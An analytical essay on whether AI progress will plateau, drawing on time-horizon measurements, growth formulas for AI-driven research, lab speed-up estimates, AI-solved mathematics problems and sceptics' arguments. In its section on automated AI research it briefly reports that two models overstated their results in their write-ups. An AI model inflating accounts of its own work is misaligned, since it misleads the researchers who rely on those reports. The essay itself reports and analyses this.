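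Progress had accelerated on the first three. The best overall description was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Companies began using much more reinforcement learning at about the same time as they began letting models think for longer, so the test can't show which change was responsible.

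WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

Epoch AI's result is good evidence against a plateau before 2026, but its test was unlikely to detect a later one. None of the eight curves had a ceiling, and only two could have shown a slowdown. Two lines with different slopes are also consistent with what Ge and colleagues proposed, since a new technology growing quickly from a low level would produce this pattern before levelling off.

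### METR's November 2026 update

METR's older tasks became too easy for the best models. By May 2026, METR's website warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A company could then have doubled its model's ability or made no progress, and the score would have been similar in both cases.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues responded in November with new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Earlier measurements had shown time horizons doubling about every four months, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. This doesn't exclude the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027, because a return to doubling every seven months would also be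 exponential.

The measured pace doesn't seem to depend much on how METR handles human times. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in those times and tried several ways of treating failed attempts and missing data. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28% to 47% when failed human attempts were counted. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. But the slope could be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would then appear shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

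The models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to become clear.

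Showing a plateau in judgment would take several measurements over time, so these weak results are not evidence of one. They do show that a forecaster watching the time-horizon chart rise steadily could miss a plateau elsewhere. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but at very different levels. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports much shorter time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

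### Earlier calls of a wall

At least three times since 2022, critics and researchers have said that AI was hitting a wall. These claims were wrong about AI progress as a whole, but each was partly right.

In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that larger language models would remain unreliable and that AI needed to combine neural networks with methods that manipulate explicit symbols. GPT-4 came out a year later and was far more capable than its predecessors, but it still presented false information as fact. Many of today's agents become more reliable by running ordinary programs and checking the results. This is at least a partial version of the combination Marcus wanted, although a neural network still controls the process.

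The second wave came in November 2024, when several news organisations reported that the newest large models were improving less than their developers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He seems to have been roughly right. Ge and colleagues estimate that base ability reached its inflection point that month, and OpenAI's reported pretraining loss fell slowly until February 2026. But the approach that would keep overall progress going was already public, because OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024.

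GPT-5 set off the third wave in August 2025. METR gave it a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which disappointed people who had expected a new version number to bring a large improvement. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought 8 hours was a real possibility by then. He found no very large jump, even though companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4.

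GPT-5's gain in time horizon over o3, released less than four months earlier, corresponds to a doubling about every 200 days, almost exactly the long-run pace METR measured. Greenblatt estimated that the best time horizons had doubled every 135 days so far in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. GPT-5 was an enormous improvement over the original GPT-4, but most of that improvement had already come with the models released in between.

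Some of the doubts in 2025 were justified. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collects reactions to GPT-5's score, including one from a reader who couldn't see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's time horizon that year. No model did, though Opus 4.5 reached about twice GPT-5's score in November. The reader was right to reject a forecast of extremely fast progress, but that was no reason to expect a plateau.

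Three false alarms don't show that the next one will also be false. Pretraining did slow down in 2024, and the field avoided a plateau only because another approach was ready. An observer in November 2024 could have known about o1-preview, but its first results were too few to show how much reasoning models would improve.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

Scott Alexander replied to plateau forecasts in his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but complains that people expect this to happen at the moment they are looking at the chart.

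The United Nations, for example, has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon level off in countries where they then kept falling. Year after year, the World Energy Outlook forecast that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. Alexander's third case is Ge and colleagues' sigmoid, which the next model released already exceeded.

These cases show that forecasters can predict plateaus too readily, but Alexander chose them because the forecasts failed. He also describes the airspeed record, which rose as jets replaced propellers and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for more speed. Extending the earlier curve would have given a badly wrong forecast. Exponential curves also gave poor forecasts in Sood and colleagues' study of 25 technologies.

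When nobody understands what drives a trend, Alexander recommends *Lindy's law*, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current period of AI progress from 2019, so by 2026 it had lasted seven years. Under the rule, the median forecast is seven more years, with a 22% chance that the period ends within two.

The calculation assumes that we are equally likely to be looking at any point in the trend's life. The trend will end within two years only if its first seven years make up at least 7/9 of its total life. The chance that we are that far along is 2/9, or 22%. More generally, the chance that a trend which has lasted T years will continue for at least another s years is

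(T / (T + s))^α

Alexander's figure uses a Pareto distribution with α = 1, though he says he isn't sure what this would mean for AI. With this value, "about as long again" describes only the median, because the mean is infinite. With α = 2, the mean is seven more years, but the median is only 2.9 years and the chance of an end within two years rises to 40%.

The starting date matters even more. If the trend began in 2017, another date Alexander mentions, the chance that it ends within two years is 18%. But he says to count from the last time the trend changed, and Epoch AI found that it sped up when reasoning models arrived. Counting from the release of o1-preview, 20 months before May 2026, the same rule would give about a 55% chance that the faster trend ends within two years.

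The rule gives the chance that the trend will end, but the end could be a speedup rather than a plateau. The earlier trend ended in 2024 because progress sped up, and the next change could be another acceleration or a return to the slower pace of 2019–2023. The rule also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment, which is doubtful because people pay most attention to a trend when it is moving unusually fast or seems to be faltering.

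Alexander wants anyone who confidently predicts a plateau to explain what will cause it or accept the default. Anyone confident that the trend will continue should have to explain why too, since even with his preferred numbers the trend has a 30% chance of ending within three years and a 50% chance within seven.

He also recommends studying the causes wherever possible. An engineer could have estimated a ramjet's top speed this way, without waiting for the record to stop rising. For AI, forecasters know most about the cost of computing power. Besides predicting a slowdown from reinforcement learning, *METR Time Horizons* warns that continuing to increase total computing power at its recent rate would cost trillions of dollars after 2030. These are reasons to expect slower progress around particular dates, even though the scores show no slowdown yet. They don't imply a ceiling, since developers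 may find ways to do more with the same computing power.

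## Whether AI that does research changes the curve

In every curve so far, people supply the research effort. A company hires researchers and buys chips, and each addition brings a smaller gain than the one before. But if AI can do AI research, a better model also adds to the effort that goes into the next one. Progress then speeds up or slows down depending on whether effort grows faster than the problems get harder.

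### The condition for acceleration

Economists often describe research with a formula like this:

growth rate of A = A^(−β) R^λ

A is the capability of the technology and R is the research input. The exponent β measures how quickly further gains get harder. If R stays fixed, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 0.5, a company has to quadruple R to double the growth rate, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.

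A convenient unit for A is the amount of AI work a company can get from a fixed set of chips. If better software doubles A, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose AI does all the research, so that R rises in proportion to A. Choosing units so that R equals A gives

growth rate of A = A^(−β) A^λ = A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If the two are equal, A grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, A keeps rising but ever more slowly. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which makes examples easy to calculate. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months:

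| Doubling of A | AI does the research, λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | AI does the research, λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 | Research input stays fixed, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Third | 8.5 | 17 | 34 |
| Fourth | 7.1 | 20 | 57 |
| Fifth | 6.0 | 24 | 96 |

With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many of them would fit into about 75 months. That can't happen, so the formula must fail before then, but it could hold for long enough to matter a great deal. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.75, each doubling takes longer than the last. Even so, the fifth doubling takes two years when AI does the research, compared with eight years when research input stays fixed. AI that does research can therefore bring a distant goal much closer without making progress accelerate.

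Published estimates of λ/β fall on both sides of 1. When A and R both grow at steady rates, the ratio is the growth rate of A divided by that of R. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, while research on chips grew by 7% a year by Bloom and colleagues' count, a ratio of 5. This didn't cause an explosion in chip research, because more transistors did not automatically mean more chip researchers. For the chess program Stockfish, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated a ratio of about 0.8 in 2024. For AI software, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in 2025, with 1.2 in the middle. A forecaster who accepts that range can't rule out either the accelerating or the slowing column of the table.

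### When computing power is the limit

AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, and better software does not manufacture chips. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree with him, uses a rough formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

To double the pace of research with the same chips, a company would have to make its researchers about 3.5 times as productive. The formula also makes the condition for acceleration harder to meet. If researchers multiply with A while chips stay fixed, R rises only as A^0.55, so the growth rate becomes A^(0.55λ−β). Now λ/β has to exceed 1.8. The accelerating field in the table has a ratio of 1.5, so it would slow down slightly, with each doubling taking about 6% longer than the last. (Some published estimates of the ratio already allow for a shortage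 of chips, and it would be a mistake to correct those twice.)

In practice, computing power grows. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by this formula raises research input 1.6-fold a year even if the researchers never improve.

The formula implies that a million times as much research labour would speed up research about 2,000-fold on the same chips, but the real limit could be much harsher. If every idea needs a large training run to test it, most of that labour would be idle. Kwa compares inputs of this kind to left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to try to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. They found that it could do so easily under one version of their model, but hardly at all under another that allowed for the growing size of the largest experiments.

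A reasonable reply is that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. If a company can train the same model with half the computing power, it can run twice as many experiments of that kind. But a discovery about small models does not always carry over to the largest ones, which keep getting bigger.

Engineering is also only part of the labour in AI research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times faster at one company would make its overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. Researchers need chips as well, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data, which better engineering does little to speed up.

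### How much faster the companies are moving

The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. They compared how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since.

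| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 has two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. "Twice as fast" also depends on the index being a fair scale, and Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on more and more of its tests.

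METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert the 80% guess into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, close to 2^0.8, and use it to move their forecasts much earlier. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

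A calculation from different data gives a similar number. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and their other work matters equally, eight times the code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5, partly because AI may write longer code for the same job. With an exponent of 0.55, the formula then gives research that is about 1.7 times as fast. The agreement is encouraging, but the exponent is a guess and lines of code are a poor measure of research.

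Some of the acceleration came from people. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview scored far above the trend in the spring, and *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company as calling the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". A single jump like this can make a trend line steeper without any lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of public models alone could be explained this way, but argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out.

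Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR criticised the redactions, which is some evidence of its independence, but readers still have to rely on its judgement for a conclusion that the public numbers support only loosely.

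Even a solid doubling would not show that λ is greater than β. Take the slowing field in the table, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.75, and suppose AI suddenly quadruples its research input. The growth rate doubles at once. If research input then rises in proportion to A, the growth rate gradually falls, returning to its old level only when A is 16 times as high. An observer in the first year would see a large speed-up even though the field is slowing down. To tell whether λ is greater than β, METR would have to see whether the growth rate keeps rising. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

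Google DeepMind found a much smaller effect, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), which describes the lab's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). The lab saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen steadily, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, but Google DeepMind attributed the higher score to more computing power and greater investment by the organisation.

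The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here is broad enough to include AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors. The two statements may be compatible. If gains get harder to find, research input has to grow just to keep the index rising at a steady rate, so AI could be contributing a lot to progress that looks no faster than before. But an executive's account of his lab's success is weaker evidence than the lab's measurements.

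OpenAI's pretraining figures are also consistent with AI speeding up progress, because the faster improvement began in early 2026, when AI was taking over more of the research. But the timing would be the same if people had found a better method by themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the chart comes from the way OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of text.

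Kaplan also gave a more general reason to expect AI that does research to matter. He wrote in December that better methods have driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at something new, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders' estimates were usually too high. The 2024 study that attributed most progress to computing power covered earlier models, so it and Kaplan could both be right. If better methods are now the main source of progress, AI can speed up progress by improving them. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, as one would expect if experiments are the limit.

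### Climbing faster and finding another hill

All these measurements concern speed, and speed alone does not get a team off a local maximum. If the two-finger typist had practised for ten hours a day, she would have got stuck at 35 words a minute sooner. In the growth formula, more research always leads to new discoveries, so the formula leaves out the possibility of getting stuck. If the present approach to AI has a ceiling below general AI, AI researchers who only refine that approach will reach the plateau sooner.

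*An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives an example of each kind of work. One AI system rewrote a small program for a single calculation on a chip and made it more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who set the task said that its strategy resembled that of the best people, "but executed better". The human example is Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. It came out of original research in 2024 and cut the training time of a small language model from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The two gains are similar in size, but Muon changed how the network learns, while the AI system sped up an existing calculation. Neither was a new approach on the scale of replacing hand-written rules with neural networks.

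*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each model was given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence about invention. Even they did not fully solve the task, which suggests that knowing the right idea was only part of the difficulty.

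Both original models also overstated their results in their write-ups. This matters more when a company has a thousand AI researchers than when it has two. If the company follows up whichever result sounds best, it will tend to pick the most exaggerated one, just as a team that tests ten useless changes once each will pick the luckiest.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) used a broader test. The researchers took two unpublished papers submitted to the conference NeurIPS, so no model could have read the answers. They gave AI agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, and each paper's original authors graded the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the same researchers describe the failed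 attempts, in which the agents gave up their most ambitious targets within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach.

That is almost exactly how a team behaves at a local maximum. But the evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders may have preferred answers that resembled their own. Six days is a short time for a research question, although an agent can do a lot of work in that time. Developers have also released stronger models since both tests. Still, the results agree with those of Kinniment and colleagues, who found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and I would be surprised if better engineering alone fixed the problem.

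### What the solved mathematical problems show

The best evidence on the other side comes from mathematics, where in 2026 AI solved problems that generations of experts had failed to solve. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that only three were withdrawn because of an error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

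Some of these problems may have gone unsolved only because nobody had the time to combine two known techniques, and a model that tries 4,000 problems will find many of that kind. Old and famous problems are less likely to be among them, because many experts have already tried the obvious combinations.

Linear programming is a good example. It means finding the best plan under a set of simple limits, such as the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient. Researchers had known efficient methods since 1979, but the number of steps they took depended on how many digits the numbers had. Decades of refinement did not remove that dependence. In November OpenAI released an AI-found method without it, along with a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, another central problem of the field. Sophie Huiberts describes both results in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly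 poly LP!* (2026).

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave the clearest account of where the ideas came from. In November they published a faster method for a different problem, finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They described their own part as checking, simplifying and explaining.

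So at least some of these problems needed new ideas, and AI supplied them. It is no longer plausible that AI can only refine what people have already found. A general lack of originality is therefore a weaker explanation for AI's failures on open-ended AI research. I think AI does worse there mostly because good ideas are harder to recognise.

A proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it with little computation. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code for such a check. If a model succeeds on one problem in ten, its users can keep the successes and discard the rest. People also chose the problems, so the model didn't have to decide what was worth proving.

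There is no such check for a new way to train AI. Suppose one idea in a thousand is good and each costs $10,000 to test. Finding a good one costs about $10 million, however quickly AI produces the ideas. A really different approach may also need a much larger test before it shows any advantage. Cheap tests can mislead too, since short runs would have ruled out some of the better recipes for reinforcement learning that Khatri and colleagues compared.

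Some parts of AI research are more like mathematics. A faster algorithm for a standard calculation is easy to check, and AI that can solve old problems in computer science should be able to find more such algorithms. Faster algorithms would also make it cheaper to run the experiments needed to test ideas that nobody can check on paper.

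## The argument for caution about general AI, premise by premise

If AI can't yet tell which of its new research ideas are good, a plateau in today's methods could still delay general AI by years. People who expect such a delay rarely set out their whole argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Every approach to a hard AI problem has eventually flattened.
2. The present approach will flatten before it reaches general AI.
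3. Nobody can say when the next approach will arrive.
4. People inside a field don't see the bend coming, so they forecast too early.

Timelines for general AI should therefore be later and wider than those of the people building it.

The present approach is to pretrain a large neural network, mostly on text, and then improve it with reinforcement learning. After release, the model's weights stay fixed until the developer trains a new version.

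### Who holds it

Karpathy's version is fairly mild. In October 2025 he told Patel that talk of a "year of agents" was overprediction and that a decade was more accurate. He meant an agent that could do the job of an employee or intern. The agents of the time impressed him, but he said they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them. He thought these problems were "tractable" but difficult. He based the ten-year estimate on intuition, after about 15 years of watching how other people's predictions turned out.

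In January 2026 Karpathy posted that agents had gone from writing about 20% of his code in November to about 80% in December. That is a big change in how he works, but it doesn't contradict his forecast, because he was still checking and editing the code himself.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is much more confident of the second premise. He thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence by themselves, because they learn from text and lack a good model of how the physical world behaves. In late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds such "world models". Gary Marcus also expects the present approach to fall short, but his solution is to combine neural networks with explicit symbols.

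Melanie Mitchell's 2021 paper is mainly about the fourth premise. Besides the first-step fallacy, she describes the mistake of assuming that tasks are as hard for machines as they are for people. A forecaster who makes this mistake will be too impressed by a program that plays chess and will underestimate the work needed to build one that can tidy a kitchen.

Rodney Brooks has done the most to make his caution testable. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, and he has scored them every January since. Many give only the earliest year he thinks something could happen. For example, he expects no robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

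### Where the present approach might run out

Nearly every approach to AI levels off eventually, but a forecaster needs to know whether it does so before or after reaching the goal. Dictionary-based translation levelled off far below the standard of a human translator. Chess programs that relied on massive search beat the world champion before they levelled off, so their plateau was irrelevant to forecasts of that win. The history of AI is a reason to expect the present approach to level off somewhere, but to show that this will happen short of general AI, a sceptic has to point to something about the approach itself.

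LeCun has offered one such argument in talks since 2023. A language model writes one token (piece of text) at a time. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then

(1 − e)^n

If the error rate per token, e, is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is almost never correct. On this argument, long tasks are out of reach unless e becomes extremely small.

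The weak point is the assumption that the model can't recover from mistakes. Patel remarked that models seem most intelligent when they detect a mistake, write that they are thinking about the problem the wrong way, and back up. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, longer answers also raised the performance ceiling, whereas LeCun's formula predicts more errors. The formula may still describe mistakes that a model can't detect.

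Karpathy's complaint about memory is harder to answer. He compares what a model learned in training to a hazy recollection, and the text in its context window to working memory. Patel gave figures for Llama 3, an older model with 70 billion parameters. Its weights hold about 0.07 bits for each token it saw in training, but during a conversation it stores 320 kilobytes for each token, about 35 million times as much. An agent can therefore use a colleague's instructions very well during a conversation without keeping any trace of them in its weights.

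Developers can let an agent keep notes and reread them, as a person with a poor memory might. If notes are enough, the present approach needs no basic change. But if an employee's skill depends on practice that nobody can write down, notes won't replace it, and developers may need a model that keeps learning on the job. Nobody has shown which is true of most cognitive work.

Karpathy also thought models were poor at going beyond what exists on the internet. The new theorems of 2026 are strong evidence against this as a general limit. They don't show how well models do on work without a clearly stated problem, but AI companies have begun to publish data about their own staff that bears on this.

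### What agents do inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's researchers use agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. OpenAI also estimated how often they finished a task that a researcher had given them without anyone stepping in:

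| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The futurist Ramez Naam used this report and similar data from Google to argue that the popular charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He does not dismiss exponential trends in general. The introduction to his sceptical essay on self-improving AI, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), credits him with predicting the rise of solar power and batteries long before most people understood it.

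Naam compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that test scores imply for the same models. The length implied by test scores was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, implied a length more than 110 times either company's figure. For the best models of 1 September, test scores implied 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That makes the companies' figures about 12 and 9 minutes.

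Twelve minutes seems hard to reconcile with agents that finish almost half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, but the two figures fit together. Assume, as METR does, that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task gets twice as long. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for OpenAI's two groups of tasks. The success rates then imply these time horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
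|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 80% of the possible tasks, if 15% were impossible | 17 minutes | 34 minutes |

This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and the 80% rows extrapolate to tasks much shorter than those the numbers cover. But it gives an 80% horizon close to Naam's, and it shows that he and his opponents are both partly right. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is within the range of METR's trends, while the 80% horizon hardly moved, as Naam says.

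One objection Naam lists is that some tasks may be impossible, for instance because a researcher asked for an analysis of data that no longer exist. The last row shows the results if 15% of the tasks were impossible and success is counted only on the others. This adjustment only doubles October's 80% horizon, so it can't explain a 33-fold gap. But it does change the trend, because the horizon then doubles in about seven months. Naam's claim about the level of real-world performance is therefore much more secure than his claim that it is growing slowly.

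Part of the gap in level comes from differences in measurement. METR times people who are new to the project, so if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, the same work counts as a shorter task for OpenAI than for METR. OpenAI's unaided success rate also counts a task as failed if someone had to answer one question. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months needed at least one intervention. An employer would not regard all of those tasks as failures.

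The rise between March and October has a different problem, because the researchers also changed what they asked agents to do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a team gave agents only these two jobs, and the share of the easier one rose from 30% to 70%, the team's average success rate would rise from 41% to 63% without any improvement in the agents. That increase is almost as large as the one OpenAI measured for two-to-four-hour tasks.

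The companies' data therefore somewhat support the second premise. They don't show a plateau, but they do show that agents are much further from doing real research unaided than their test scores suggest. The gap is 33-fold, or about five doublings. If real work improves as fast as the 50% horizon did, agents will need a little over two years to reach the level that the tests already imply. If it improves as slowly as the 80% horizon in the second row, they will need about eight years. Jobs that tolerate failure half the time may be on the faster schedule. Jobs that need reliable work are on the slower one, for the same reason that self-driving cars took so long to make each further tenfold cut in their failure rate.

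OpenAI's interviews provide mixed evidence on whether judgement is a lasting barrier. Researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said an agent had helped produce important pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over agents in ideas.

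### Scheduling the next approach

The third premise is true if it means that nobody can predict exactly when the next approach will arrive. But a forecaster who knows how often new approaches have arrived in the past can still estimate how long the wait might be.

Karpathy said that he had lived through "two or three" shifts that suddenly made the whole field look different, and that they come with "almost surprising regularity". Two or three in 15 years is about one every six years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the wait depends mostly on how many more general AI needs:

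| New approaches still needed | Even chance of having them all within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 14 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 23 years |
| 3 | 16 years | 32 years |

The rate could be higher in the future, since the field has more researchers than before and AI now helps them. It could also be lower if researchers have already found the easier ideas. But the number of approaches still needed, which could be zero, matters more than either of these effects.

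Long trends also include past changes of approach. The time-horizon trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), for example, starts in 2019. Since then, developers have learned to train models to follow instructions and then to reason at length before answering. Anyone who extends the trend already assumes that advances like these will keep coming, so adding a further delay for the next one would count that delay twice.

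This answer to the third premise holds for changes of the size seen in the trend. All the models METR used to establish the trend are transformers, a neural network design introduced in 2017. If general AI needs a larger change, such as a model whose weights keep changing as it works, the trend includes no example of how long such a change takes.

Karpathy's early career shows how a team can misjudge what has to come first. Around 2013, researchers began training agents to play Atari games, and OpenAI later adopted the same focus. Karpathy doubted that games would lead to general AI, so he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks this was far too early. The agent pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and learned only when it happened to earn a reward. If a task takes ten correct actions in a row, each chosen from 20 options, a random agent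 succeeds about once in 10 trillion tries.

Today's computer-using agents start from a language model, which already encodes some information about what a button marked "Submit" does. Karpathy had chosen a useful goal, but the field first had to develop language models, which didn't look like a step towards it. A forecaster in 2016 would have had to foresee the need for language models in order to predict when agents would be able to use web pages.

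In 2018 Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2024 he judged that this had come true in 2023 with ChatGPT and other large language models. That judgment may have been generous, since these models are a form of deep learning, but his timing was good even though he had not known what the new thing would be.

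### Who has forecast badly

Early forecasts have a poor record in self-driving, machine translation and several other fields. People who check sceptical forecasts find many bad ones too. Dan Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* reviews forecasts by Zitron, a widely read critic of the AI industry, who described Meta in November 2024 as "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron's forecast was about Meta's business, though, and a company can prosper without its AI improving. In 2022 Luu had also reviewed predictions by futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong.

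The cautious researchers have done better than Zitron, but some of their forecasts now look too late:

- In 2018 Brooks expected no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. His forecast survives only if a car that can ask remote staff for help doesn't count as driverless.
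- In 2021 Mitchell named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder than many people expected. She was right about the past, but ChatGPT appeared the next year.
- In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a bet that AI would fail at least three of five tests in 2029. One was to turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's model is already much of the way there, since nearly half of its mathematics papers came with such code. Another was to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which seems much further off.

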